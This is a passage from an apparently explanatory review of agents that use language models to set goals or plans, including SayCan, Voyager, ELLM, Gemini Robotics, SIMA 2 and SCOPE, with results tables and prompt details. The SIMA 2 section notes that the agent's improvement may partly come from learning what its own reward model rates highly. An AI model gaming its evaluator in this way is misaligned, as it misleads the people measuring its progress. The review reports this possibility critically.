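The SayCan experiments used 101 instructions, a one-armed robot on wheels, 15 common kitchen objects and 5 locations. Some instructions needed one skill, and others needed more than ten in a row. The robot worked in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. The main language model was PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters (values set during training). Three people judged whether the chosen steps could fulfil each instruction, and three judged whether the robot fulfilled it. The majority decided in both cases.

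| Version | Correct plan | Correct execution |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan with PaLM, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan with PaLM, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| SayCan with FLAN | 70% | 61% |
| PaLM ranks the skills, no affordance function | 67% | – |
| PaLM writes freely, a program finds the closest skill | 74% | – |

Compared with ranking by PaLM alone, adding the affordance function raised the share of correct plans from 67 to 84 per cent, which halved the errors. Compared with the version in which PaLM wrote its steps freely, the gain was 10 percentage points. Both gains are smaller than the near doubling of performance claimed in the paper's introduction. The table of results gives only planning figures for the versions without an affordance function.

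The affordance function helped most when the right step depended on the state of the room. Eleven instructions were tested from different stages of completion. For example, when told to put a can of Coke on the counter, the robot might already be holding the can. SayCan planned 64 per cent of these instructions correctly, compared with 18 per cent when PaLM ranked the skills without the affordance function. For 15 instructions in simple, explicit wording, both methods planned 93 per cent correctly.

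PaLM alone did better when it wrote freely than when it ranked the list of known skills, so restricting it to that list did not by itself improve the plans. The restriction did make the affordance function usable, since that function can only score skills it was trained on.

Changing the language model also made a large difference. With FLAN, an older model with 137 billion parameters tuned to follow instructions, the robot had the wrong plan for 30 per cent of instructions and failed to carry out 39 per cent. With PaLM and the same robot and skills, those figures fell to 16 and 26 per cent. Even with PaLM, Ahn and colleagues attribute 65 per cent of the errors to the language model and 35 per cent to the affordance function. In long tasks, PaLM often stopped too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack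 that isn't an apple, but did better when it first wrote an explanation of what the person wanted.

The robot could not always carry out a correct plan. After the researchers added skills for drawers, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only a third of them. The researchers name the range and reliability of the skills as the system's main bottleneck. The robot also needed the language model to break instructions into steps. When the researchers gave each whole instruction directly to the network that controls the arm, the robot completed none of the 101 instructions.

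### A free choice and a fixed list

In Voyager, GPT-4 can propose any task that fits in a sentence, including tasks that Wang and colleagues never thought of. Some of these are impossible, such as crafting a copper sword, which the game doesn't have. GPT-4 often has to write a new skill for the task, so a bad proposal can waste up to four rounds of work. SayCan chooses from a list of skills, so it can't propose a nonexistent action, but if a request needs a skill that isn't on the list, it can at best choose a similar one. ELLM's open-ended and yes-or-no prompts involved the same trade-off.

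The two systems also differ in who chooses the larger goal. A person tells the SayCan robot to deal with a spill, and the model contributes the steps and their order. For Voyager, Wang and colleagues asked for variety, and GPT-4 turned that into particular tasks, such as making a shovel. A person could judge SayCan's plan by whether it would clean up the spill, but there is no such test for whether making a shovel was a good idea at that point in the game.

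### A current robot that writes its own steps

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), control physical robots, as SayCan does, but with some of the freedom of Voyager. One model, the orchestrator, receives the person's request and images of the scene. It breaks the task into steps, writes each one in ordinary language, and decides when to move on to the next. An action model then turns each instruction into movements of the robot's arms. Because the orchestrator can write any instruction, it has to take account of what the action model can do. In SayCan, the affordance function did this.

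In the team's example, a person asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With permission, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends the action model an instruction to put the rain jacket in the suitcase. The action model breaks this instruction into steps of a few seconds, such as taking the jacket out of the wardrobe, and sometimes into single movements, such as closing the gripper. It writes these steps as text before it acts. During one test, a humanoid robot dropped a water bottle from its right hand, and the model's next written step was to pick it up with the left. SayCan would have continued as if the robot were still holding the bottle, unless the affordance scores happened to redirect it.

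The team tested the system on eight long tasks with two types of two-armed robot. Some tasks required a web search, for instance to find out how to sort rubbish, and one had nine steps. The main measure was a progress score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks. The action model alone scored at most 44 per cent. With the orchestrator, scores were often close to 80 per cent.

The orchestrator was a version of Gemini called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, optimised for reasoning about the physical world. The team also tried an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same role, and sorted the failures by cause:

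| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model couldn't complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better planning, so a general-purpose model was not enough to produce reliable steps, even though it was far more capable than PaLM. The action model also had fewer failures, although it was the same in both columns. The better orchestrator may have written instructions that were easier to carry out, but with eight tasks the difference could also be chance.

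In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a successor to this orchestrator, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes plans for tasks that last several minutes, and teams of robots that work together. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a new safety benchmark for models that direct an action model, which covers whether the orchestrator enforces safety constraints, recognises what is physically feasible and asks a person when something is unclear. SayCan needed a separate, trained function to estimate feasibility, whereas here the model that writes the steps is expected to judge it.

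### A current game agent with a model that sets its tasks

SIMA 2, also from Google DeepMind, plays commercial video games the way a person does, seeing only the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a small Gemini model with further training, mostly on recordings of people playing (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025).

Voyager didn't need this training because it had ready-made commands for the basic actions. Without the training, the small Gemini model succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of attempts at the team's tasks in the games used to train SIMA 2, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0 per cent. SIMA 2 approached human performance on these tasks. In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. The earlier SIMA 1, which was not built on Gemini, completed tasks in only two.

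For these tests, the SIMA Team supplied the tasks. To let the agent improve in a new game without more recordings, they added two other Gemini models. The task setter gives the agent an instruction, based on the current situation, that the agent can probably carry out, much as GPT-4 does in Voyager. The reward model then scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent trains on its own scored attempts. Because the score depends on the task setter's instruction, that instruction affects the agent's training, as in ELLM but unlike in Voyager and SayCan.

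The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to SIMA 2. They first left out the task setter and used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them, but after several rounds of training it scored above 50 on every task and had a higher average than experienced human players. However, the scores came from the same reward model that had guided the training. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the agent learning what that model rates highly, and the scores can't be used to separate this from real progress on the tasks.

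When the team switched on the task setter, they told it to focus on skills that matter for progress in the game, including gathering, crafting and building. It also received the agent's scores so that it could assign more practice where the agent was weak. The agent struggled with the crafting menu because it works differently from the menus in the training games, but eventually learned to use it. The trained agent got much further in ASKA than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. In this final test, a person rather than the task setter gave the agent its instructions one after another, as in ELLM's tests on specific tasks.

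## What do the designers of these systems still write by hand?

In ELLM, Voyager and SayCan, a language model chooses the goals or the steps, but the appendices of the three papers contain many pages of handwritten prompts, templates and code. Some of this material only sets the format of an answer. The rest is designer knowledge, much like the bonuses in DenseDoorKey, because it determines which goals are worth pursuing, what the model and the agent can perceive, and which actions are available.

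### The instructions behind Voyager's choice of tasks

Voyager's overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible is only a small part of its prompt. Wang and colleagues also tell GPT-4 to act as a mentor to a player who wants to become the best in the world. The player should look for rare resources, make better tools and equipment from better materials, and repeat a task only when necessary. Each task must be a short phrase such as "Mine [quantity] [block]", with similar patterns for crafting, smelting, killing, cooking and equipping.

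The designers also exclude some tasks. GPT-4 may not propose building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore rather than stay in one place. It should also avoid tasks that it can't verify from the player's status, which includes inventory and health. This excludes all placing, building, planting and trading, because GPT-4 can't see the game and so can't check, for example, whether four torches are in place.

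These instructions closely match how Wang and colleagues measured progress, by the variety of items and the speed of making better tools. The prompt contains no ordered list of tools, so GPT-4 still had to work out which item to pursue next and what it required. When the researchers replaced its choices with a curriculum they designed by hand, Voyager did worse. They point out that such a curriculum takes a lot of expertise and can't respond to the character's situation. GPT-4 therefore contributed something the hand-made curriculum lacked, but the designers set the general direction.

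The other prompts contain smaller hints. GPT-3.5, which generates and answers questions about the situation, receives sample questions such as how to obtain diamond ore and why a stone pickaxe is better than a wooden one. The sample code for GPT-4 includes comments that iron ore is usually underground and pigs are usually on the surface. GPT-4 could very likely have supplied all this itself, so the hints may have added little, but none of the paper's ablations removed them.

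### Removing the ban on building

The ban on building tasks reflects what GPT-4 could perceive as well as what the designers wanted. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) used GPT-4o, a later model that accepts images, and gave it screenshots from the character's viewpoint. They also replaced the lines that discouraged building with ones that encouraged it, and added instructions to gather 16 blocks of dirt before any building task and to look for open ground. In 50 iterations, the new system completed 2.75 different structures on average, whereas the original Voyager couldn't build any without human help.

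We can't tell how much of this came from the screenshots and how much from the prompt. Smyth and Suglia tested a version with screenshots and only minimal changes to the prompts, but they measured how quickly it made pickaxes, not whether it built anything. In principle, both changes are necessary, because a model instructed not to build would not propose a house, and it could not check one without screenshots.

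Smyth and Suglia also set the tasks themselves in a separate test of five structures. The agent attempted each structure ten times, and by their own check, 18 of the 50 attempts succeeded. It built a staircase in 6 of 10 attempts but a plain wall in only 2. The prompt described the staircase as a row of poles, each taller than the last, and didn't explain how to make a wall. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the description helped. If they are right, one sentence of designer knowledge made the staircase easier for the agent than the wall, even though the staircase looks harder to build. Ten attempts at each structure are too few to be sure.

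### Seven ready-made goals in ELLM's prompt

For Crafter, Du and colleagues gave Codex a list of eight verbs and two example scenes with suitable goals. The goals for a scene with a plant, a tree and a skeleton are "eat plant", "chop tree" and "attack skeleton". The other scene adds "drink water", "chop grass", "attack cow" and "place plant". The examples are meant to show Codex the format, but they also give it seven correct answers.

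Du and colleagues counted how many of the good goals were already examples in the prompt. ELLM agents earned rewards for 10 different good goals, 6 of which were in the prompt. Codex suggested 15, of which 7, or 47 per cent, were in the prompt (the paper gives 50 per cent). It suggested 51 different goals in total, but only 8 of the 44 that were not in the prompt were good. Even so, 64.9 per cent of its suggestions were good, because it repeated good goals more often than bad ones.

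The agents explored about as well as before in the preliminary test with a different prompt, which had one example scene and just two goals, "eat plant" and "attack skeleton". This is evidence against the possibility, raised by these counts, that the agents mainly learned what the examples contained. The other five answers were therefore not essential. Codex must have suggested enough useful goals without them, even though only 34.1 per cent of its suggestions in that test were good.

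The test does not show that the designers could have written less, because Du and colleagues replaced the missing examples with nine rules. They told the model not to suggest impossible or undesirable actions, such as eating a skeleton, and to give priority to the object in front of the player and to things the agent hadn't yet achieved. They also told it to use its knowledge of Minecraft and described the game as "Minecraft-like", while the original prompt mentioned only "a game". The name lets the model draw on what it has read about a game with very similar rules. The new prompt had fewer answers but more rules and the name of a similar game, so the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. A run without examples or rules would have shown how much Codex could do with only a scene and a list of verbs.

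The examples in a prompt needn't contain the answers to the tasks. Those in the Housekeep prompt show that a dirty spoon doesn't belong on a chair, a mixing bowl belongs in the dishwasher and a clean sock belongs in a drawer. None of these objects is among the misplaced ones in the four tasks, so the examples mainly demonstrate the format.

### SayCan's example plans

Ahn and colleagues wrote 17 example requests for SayCan, each with a complete plan. For instance, the robot throws away a coffee cup by finding it, picking it up, going to the trash can and putting it down. To see how many examples were necessary, they tested 50 instructions in a text-only simulator. It supplied affordance values that fitted the correct answer, so the results are not estimates of how the robot would perform:

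| Examples in the prompt | Correct steps | Correct steps, ending with "done" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 64% |
| 4 | 84% | 82% |
| 17 | 88% | 88% |

Without examples, the language model chose the right steps for about half of the instructions. It rarely ended the plan correctly, but writing "done" at the end is a SayCan convention rather than knowledge about kitchen tasks, and one example was often enough to teach it. The rise from 52 to 88 per cent in the middle column is harder to interpret, because the examples show both the format and the usual order of steps.

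When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, they also added example plans that nearly gave the answers to the test instructions. The example plan for restocking orange juice was to go to the drawers, open one, put the juice in and close it. One test instruction was to restock the Coke into the drawer, so the language model could copy that plan and replace the juice with Coke. SayCan's perfect planning score on drawer requests is therefore weak evidence that the model could have worked out the order of the steps by itself.

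The designers also worded the skill labels with some care. Because SayCan scores the exact words, a misspelling or "a" instead of "an" can lower the score of a sensible step. Too many examples about apples would distort the scores of skills that involve apples.

### Descriptions of the state

The simulator stores what is on each square, and ELLM's state captioner looks up the corresponding words and puts them into a template that begins "You see", so it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image. Du and colleagues also gave this text to the agent's own network along with the image, and these agents explored better than agents given only the image.

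The template leaves out how many trees there are and where they are. One later test required the agent to place two plants in a row, but the captioner could not describe a row. A language model can still write such a goal, but its prompt won't show whether the goal makes sense in the current scene.

The captions of the agent's actions are simpler still, since each one repeats the action's name, such as "eat cow". The designers chose these names and put the same verbs in the prompt, so the goals and captions can easily match.

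Outside a simulator, someone has to replace this free and accurate information. Du and colleagues trained an action captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. Agents that used the captioner explored less well, but still fairly well. Du and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments, training a captioner might be less efficient than collecting demonstrations or programming the reward by hand. In those environments, ELLM would not save the designer any work.

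Voyager's description of the state also comes from the game's internal data. It names the types of block within 32 blocks of the character, for example. But GPT-4 doesn't get the whole description from the start, because Wang and colleagues wrote a schedule that adds information as the character completes tasks:

| Tasks completed | Information added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | Basic tools and materials in the inventory, equipment, nearby blocks, position |
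| 5 | Nearby creatures |
| 7 | The full inventory |
| 10 | The type of landscape, other blocks seen recently |
| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, GPT-3.5's questions and answers |

Voyager's designers introduced this schedule so that it would start with basic skills and move on to more complex and varied ones. At first, they tell GPT-4 about logs, planks, sticks and pickaxes but not animals, so it is more likely to propose making a tool than hunting a pig. The order of the tasks therefore depends partly on what the designers withhold. They used the same schedule in all their experiments, so we don't know how much it contributed.

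SayCan's language model normally gets no description of the room, but the robot is given the locations of objects, which Ahn and colleagues assumed were known. "Find a sponge" makes the robot drive to stored coordinates. In the version that explains a request before planning, the prompt begins with a typed list of the 15 objects and six locations in the scene.

### Actions, functions and skills

ELLM has no ready-made skills, but its designers chose the actions. Each of the 260 actions in their version of Crafter combines one of 13 verbs with one of 19 nouns or no noun. The designers also made the agent's attacks stronger and halved the wood needed for a crafting table. These changes made learning slightly easier but did not change which methods did best.

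In Voyager, the designers supplied much more of the behaviour. GPT-4 writes programs using eight functions by Wang and colleagues and commands from Mineflayer, an existing library for controlling a Minecraft character. `craftItem` finds a crafting table within 32 blocks, walks the character there, looks up the recipe and makes the item. `mineBlock` searches for blocks by name and distance, without checking whether the character could see them, and collects them. Other functions explore, smelt, fight, place blocks and use chests. A program GPT-4 writes to mine iron therefore doesn't need to specify how to walk to the ore or swing a pickaxe.

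These functions also provide much of the feedback that GPT-4 uses to correct its programs. Wang and colleagues wrote them to report the missing ingredient when an attempt fails, as with the two missing sticks in the stone shovel example. With only a "failed" message, GPT-4 would have had to work out the cause from its knowledge of the recipe.

SayCan needed the most work. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills in seven families, involving 17 objects, based on what a person might ask a robot to do in a kitchen. Over 11 months, people steered 10 robots with virtual-reality controllers and recorded 68,000 demonstrations. The robots then made 276,000 attempts on their own, and the researchers added the 12,000 successful ones to the training data. They discarded recordings in which the robot hit something, disturbed other objects or tried something impossible.

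In the main experiments, the designers used trained policies for only some skills. The robot used a learned policy to pick up objects, a planned arm movement to put them down, and stored locations to drive. The designers left out some skills, such as knocking an object over, because long tasks seldom require them. They also left out drawers at first because the robot didn't open them reliably enough.

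The affordance values are likewise a mixture of training and handwork. For picking up an object, the trained network produces a value v, and the researchers convert it as follows:

affordance = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1.

SayCan's designers convert values to affordances using limits of 0.2 and 0.5, which they found by experiment, so a value of 0.35 becomes an affordance of 0.5. They set other affordances by hand. Putting an object down always gets 1, because they expected the language model to place this step after picking the object up. Ending the plan always gets 0.1, so that the robot stops if nothing else is feasible. SayCan therefore chooses "done" over putting something down only if the language model gives "done" more than ten times the probability.

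### Filters for repeated goals

All three systems need some way to avoid repeating a goal. When Du and colleagues removed ELLM's filter for goals already achieved in an episode, the agent kept repeating a few easy goals and did not explore widely. A suggestion such as "chop tree" still makes sense after the agent has chopped a tree, so common sense alone isn't enough to determine when the agent should move on.

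In SayCan, a hand-written rule stops the robot from repeating a skill that would have no effect, such as going to the table when it is already there. Voyager leaves more of the decision to repeat to GPT-4, which can repeat a task when that seems necessary.

### Moving to a new environment

Within a single environment, it is largely true that designers write all this only once and the system can then handle many tasks. Voyager used the same prompts and functions for 63 items and in new worlds. SayCan's 101 instructions all drew on one set of skills. Writing a plan by hand for each instruction would have been tedious, and the plans would have been useless for the next request. The language model also handled requests the designers hadn't prepared for. Although the example plans were in English, SayCan planned 11 of 12 test requests correctly in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

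A new environment requires much more rewriting, as two of the papers show. When Du and colleagues took ELLM from Crafter to Housekeep, they kept the learning algorithm, the filter for repeated goals and the idea of rewarding suggested goals. But they wrote a new prompt, new captioners and a new list of possible goals, and switched from open-ended to yes-or-no questions. Ahn and colleagues also published a version of SayCan for a different robot that puts coloured blocks into bowls. It still combines a language model's scores with affordances, but it has different skills and labels and gets its affordances from an object detector.

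We can predict that designers adapting Voyager to a game without mining or crafting would have to change the control functions, the state description, the information schedule and most of the prompts. They could keep the cycle of proposing, programming and checking, the method of storing skills and the limit of four rounds. If the language model knew little about the new game, they would also need to find a source of information about it. Wang and colleagues included an optional Minecraft wiki for the question-answering step and say that such a source would help in less familiar domains.

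Prompts may also need revision when only the language model changes. Smyth and Suglia ran Voyager with GPT-4o and made minimal changes to the prompts, but they had to add an instruction about the format of the answers. Voyager took 19 iterations to make a stone pickaxe, compared with 11 in the original experiments, and made an iron pickaxe in two of three runs, compared with all three originally. With only three runs per version, the slower progress could be chance, but the old prompts did not work better with the newer model.

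Text and code that name particular things, such as a tree, a furnace or a sponge, generally have to be rewritten for a new environment, while code that names none can be reused unchanged. The amount of work varies widely. A new caption template for a simulator might take an afternoon, and a current coding model could probably draft it. Gallego's coding agents wrote whole programs for Craftax, though they could read the game's source code. A robot that has to handle unfamiliar objects may need new demonstrations, which can't be produced by editing a prompt.

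The table lists what each system's designers supplied, with Crafter as the example for ELLM.

| Part | ELLM | Voyager | SayCan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instructions | Suggest the best actions for the scene | Seek variety, rare resources and better tools | List the robot's steps for a request |
| Examples in the prompt | Two scenes with seven goals | A first task, sample questions and sample code | 17 requests with complete plans |
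| Description of the state | Template filled with simulator data | Game data, added to the prompt on a schedule | None for the language model; stored object locations for the robot |
| Action vocabulary | 13 verbs and 19 nouns | Eight control functions and Mineflayer commands | Labels of the available skills |
| Skills | None; the agent learns by trial and error | None at the start; GPT-4 writes them | Trained with 68,000 demonstrations, or scripted |
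| Goal filters | No repeats within an episode | No building or uncheckable tasks; few repeats | Fixed list of skills; no repeats without effect |
| Success test | Similarity between caption and goal | Verdict of a second GPT-4 instance | Human ratings of videos during training |

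## How much of the result comes from what the model has read?

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 no ordered list of Minecraft tools, yet in all three runs Voyager progressed from wooden tools to iron ones. GPT-4 had very likely read about that order, because so much has been written about the game. Two kinds of experiment can show how much of an agent's success comes from such reading. Researchers can keep the agent but replace the source of its goals with a random list, a person or a weaker model, for example. They can also change the rules of the game so that what the model has read about it is wrong.

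### Replacing Voyager's curriculum

Wang and colleagues tried two replacements for the tasks that GPT-4 proposed. In one, the random curriculum, they drew each new task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained in its own runs. Voyager then obtained 93 per cent fewer different items, which would leave about 4 of the original 63. The tasks were all possible, so the problem was their timing. If the first draw is an iron chestplate, GPT-4 has four rounds to write a program that finds the wood, stone, iron and fuel. If it fails, nothing is added to the skill library, and the next draw may be just as hard.

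The order of the tasks therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't have to come from text. The game's data contain the recipes, so a short program could list the items whose ingredients the character already has or can collect, and pick one the character hasn't made yet. This program would use no text about Minecraft, so if it did as well as GPT-4, GPT-4's reading would explain little of Voyager's success. The paper's ablations don't include this comparison.

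The hand-made curriculum is also a weaker comparison than it first appears. It has ten steps:

1. Mine 3 wood logs.
2. Craft a crafting table.
3. Craft a wooden pickaxe.
4. Mine 11 cobblestone.
5. Craft a stone pickaxe.
6. Craft a furnace.
7. Mine 3 iron ore.
8. Smelt the iron ore.
9. Craft an iron pickaxe.
10. Mine a diamond.

This ten-step list is a sensible route to a diamond, but the researchers scored it by the number of different items collected. A character that completes every step has about a dozen kinds of item, including planks and sticks, plus whatever it picks up on the way, so the list could hardly match Voyager's 63. Its lower score shows that a short plan for one goal is a poor plan for collecting many things, not that GPT-4 knows more than a Minecraft player about the order in which to make tools.

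In the same experiments, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 proposed the tasks and checked the results in both versions, so the gain measures programming ability. Wang and colleagues never tested a weaker model for proposing tasks.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as sources of goals

Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, did make that comparison, with a system called DLLM. Its agent has a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The agent can therefore practise in imagined sequences, here of 15 steps, as well as in the game. In Crafter, the language model suggests five goals every ten steps of real play. During practice, the agent earns a bonus when the predicted description of an event comes close enough to one of those goals:

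r = α · (w₁i₁ + … + w₅i₅)

Here w₁ to w₅ are the cosine similarities between the event and the five goals. A similarity counts only if it is above 0.5, and only the first time this happens in a sequence. The factors i₁ to i₅ depend on how familiar each goal is, so a goal that keeps coming up is worth less and less. The constant α sets the size of the bonus. As in ELLM, the language model doesn't learn.

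Liu and colleagues ran DLLM with each of the two models and also checked the goals that the models suggested:

| DLLM in Crafter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 1 million steps | 24.4% | 26.4% |
| Score after 5 million steps | 37.6% | 38.1% |
| Goals that were feasible and not yet achieved | 17.4% | 38.2% |
| Goals whose conditions were not met at the time | 20.6% | 38.8% |
| Goals that are never possible in Crafter | 8.3% | 10.8% |

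GPT-4 suggested more than twice as many goals that the agent could pursue and hadn't yet achieved. It also suggested more goals that the agent couldn't achieve at the time, or at all. The two versions were 2 points apart after 1 million steps and half a point apart after 5 million, when the scores of individual runs varied by more than a point. The earlier gap is therefore more likely to be real. Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that a stronger language model makes a better agent. On these figures, it may give the agent a faster start, but it makes little difference later.

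The bonus may explain why the choice of model mattered so little. As in ELLM, goals the agent can't achieve never earn it a bonus, and a good goal needs to appear only a few times before the agent starts working towards it.

The choice of model seems to have mattered more in AdaRefiner, which refines its prompts with feedback from the agent. In the same table of results, it scored 28.2 per cent with GPT-4 and 23.4 per cent with GPT-3.5 after 5 million steps. A better model can therefore raise the score by several points, depending on how the rest of the system uses its answers.

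Another experiment with DLLM separates general knowledge of the game from knowledge of the agent's situation. Liu and colleagues gave the language model no information about the agent, so it could only name goals that make sense somewhere in a game of this kind. The agent did much worse than before but still outperformed Dynalang, a method that received the language model's goals as text but no bonus for reaching them. This suggests that rewarding generally sensible goals is useful even when they aren't matched to the agent's situation. The rest of the benefit depended on the description of the scene, which comes from a captioner that the researchers wrote.

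### What no text can tell the model

The importance of that description is clearer in HomeGrid, a simulated house where the agent gets tasks such as finding the papers. GPT-4 may have learned from its training text that papers often lie on desks, but it can't have learned where they are in this house. Liu and colleagues tested how often its goals were correct with three levels of information. When GPT-4 had only the task and what the agent could see, 52.6 per cent of its goals were correct. Adding the location and state of the objects relevant to the task raised this to 61.6 per cent. Giving the same details for every object, plus instructions for opening the bins, raised it to 66.9 per cent.

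Agents with more information also learned better. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that always received the correct goal, and these did no better than agents whose GPT-4 goals were right two-thirds of the time. So the agents could tolerate a fair number of mistakes, at least in a small house where they also earned the task's own reward.

The missing information can also be about the rules, and then someone can put it into the prompt. SPRING, another system that plays Crafter, does this. According to Wang and colleagues, it uses GPT-4 to extract the rules from game manuals, then answers a set of linked questions and chooses the next action. Liu and colleagues list its score alongside those of other agents that use GPT-4 to choose actions and don't train a network by trial and error:

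| Agent in Crafter | Score |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.6% |
| GPT-4 alone, step by step | 3.4% |
| ReAct with GPT-4 | 8.3% |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 12.8% |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 27.3% |
| Human experts | 50.5% |

GPT-4 alone did only slightly better than chance, even though Crafter is modelled on a game that its training data covers well. Reading about a game is clearly not enough for a model to play it. SPRING scored eight times as high with the same model, but we can't tell from the table how much of this came from the manual, because SPRING also breaks each decision into ordered questions. ReAct and Reflexion, which add reasoning and self-criticism, scored higher than GPT-4 alone but far below SPRING.

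A manual changes where the knowledge comes from, but not necessarily how much of it the system needs. If the model didn't read about the game during training, someone has to find a document that contains the rules, and for a new game or a factory there may be none. SGRL's designers similarly supplied knowledge themselves, by putting Craftax's achievements and the materials for each step into the prompt.

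### Subgoals from a person and from a model

In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) compared subgoals from a language model with subgoals from the researchers. Their agent plays TextCraft, a simplified, text-only version of Minecraft. In each game it receives an item to make and a list of crafting commands. It has to work out which ingredients it can collect and which it must craft first, and it earns a reward only if it makes the item.

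SCOPE has two small networks, a manager that proposes subgoals and an employee that carries them out. Both first learn from 500,000 recorded games. Before this training, a language model looks at 50 of the recordings and writes a Python function that cuts any recording into stages, each ending with certain items in the inventory. It also writes the test for whether the agent has reached such a stage. SCOPE doesn't use the language model after that.

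In one recording, the player makes birch trapdoors. The language model's function turns this into three subgoals: 1 birch log, 6 birch planks, and 1 trapdoor. Lu and colleagues' own rule instead sets a subgoal from the contents of the inventory each time the player crafts something. It gives three subgoals: 4 planks and 1 log, then 8 planks, then 2 trapdoors and 2 planks. Lu and colleagues find their own subgoals easier to interpret. The model's are also readable in this example, although one log yields only four planks, so the agent has to find out that it needs a second log.

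| Subgoals in TextCraft | Games won |
|---|---|
| Researchers' rule | 58% |
| Language model's function | 56% |
| None; the agent pursues the final item directly | 28% |

The first two rows differ by 2 percentage points. Lu and colleagues set aside 1,000 recordings for testing, and if the success rates come from 1,000 games each, chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Subgoals of either kind doubled the success rate, so having subgoals mattered far more than who wrote them.

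The language model hardly had to rely on what it had read, because the recordings already contained the solutions. The people who built the recordings had supplied every recipe to the program that generated them. That program followed the best sequence of steps but inserted a random action 10 per cent of the time. The language model had to notice where one stage ended and the next began, which takes skill in reading logs rather than knowledge about trapdoors. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's reading was as good as the researchers' expertise.

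Lu and colleagues also list results for ADaPT, an agent that uses a language model to plan during the game. It won 58 per cent of games with either GPT-4o or Mistral Small 3, 52 per cent with GPT-3.5, 43 per cent with GPT-4o mini, 13 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and none with Claude 3 Haiku. These differences are far larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in DLLM. But TextCraft states the recipes in each game's instructions, so the differences in ADaPT's results probably reflect how well each model follows a long procedure rather than how much it has read about crafting. ADaPT also has no training phase in which an agent could learn to ignore bad advice.

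*Words as Beacons* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues, 2024) uses a different design that lets researchers study the accuracy of the goals more directly. Language models set subgoals in MiniGrid, the library that includes DoorKey. At the start of an episode, the model receives a description of the whole map and lists the subgoals in order, such as a key and then a door. The prompt contains no worked examples. The agent sees only the squares in front of it and gets a bonus of α(1 − t/t_max) for each subgoal it reaches, where t is the number of steps taken, t_max is the step limit for the episode and α is a constant.

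Training takes far too many episodes to query a language model at the start of each one. The researchers therefore queried three models, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, on a sample of maps and compared their answers with those of an oracle, such as a human expert, that knows the right subgoals, to estimate how often and how badly each model goes wrong. For most of the experiments, they trained the agents on simulated subgoals with errors of the same kind and frequency. For example, if a model often named the wrong object, the simulation sometimes replaced the right object with another one on the map.

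Agents trained on Llama's error pattern did best in most environments, and those trained on DeepSeek's often did worst, though the gap was smaller in simpler environments. The way the designer expressed the subgoals appeared to matter more than which of the three models, each trained on different text, supplied them. Agents did better when a subgoal described an object by its type, colour and state, using the same encoding as their observations, than when it gave a position relative to the agent. Language models also have trouble locating objects on a grid.

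Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues report that their agents learned 30 to 200 times faster than those of two earlier methods, AMIGo and L-AMIGo. In both earlier methods, the network that sets the goals starts with no knowledge and has to learn which goals are useful. This suggests that prior knowledge saves a lot of time. However, part of the language model's advantage is that it gets the whole map, and the simulated goals need an oracle to supply correct answers for the sample.

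### Goals that name the wrong things

SCOPE also damaged the language model's subgoals on purpose by swapping a randomly chosen share of the item names for other names, with the same swaps in training and testing. The recipes and the final item stayed the same. With a quarter of the names swapped, the agent reached 29 per cent of its subgoals and won 9 per cent of its games. With all of them swapped, it won 2 per cent.

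A task fails if any necessary step goes wrong, so getting a quarter of the names wrong can spoil more than a quarter of the tasks. Suppose a task has three subgoals, each with one item name. The chance that all three names are still right is 0.75³, or 42 per cent. If the agent won 56 per cent of those games, as before, and lost all the others, it would win about 24 per cent overall. Longer tasks contain more names, so the agent would win fewer of them, which may explain part of the gap between 24 and 9 per cent.

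The agent without any subgoals won 28 per cent of its games, three times as many as the agent with a quarter of its names swapped. Wrong subgoals were much worse than none. This seems to conflict with DLLM and ELLM, whose agents coped well with a large share of bad suggestions. The difference probably lies in what the agent does with a bad goal. ELLM's agent has several goals at once, can't earn any reward from most of the bad ones, and is free to do something else. SCOPE's employee pursues one subgoal at a time, and the swapped names send it after items that exist but are of no use. The same names are also wrong in every game, so good suggestions don't make up for bad ones over time.

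Lu and colleagues also tested vaguer subgoals by removing the quantities, so that "6 planks" became "planks". Performance fell, but the agent still did better than without subgoals. A language model that remembers which materials a recipe needs, but not how many, would therefore still be useful, though one that confidently recalls a recipe from a different game might not be.

### Minecraft with other recipes

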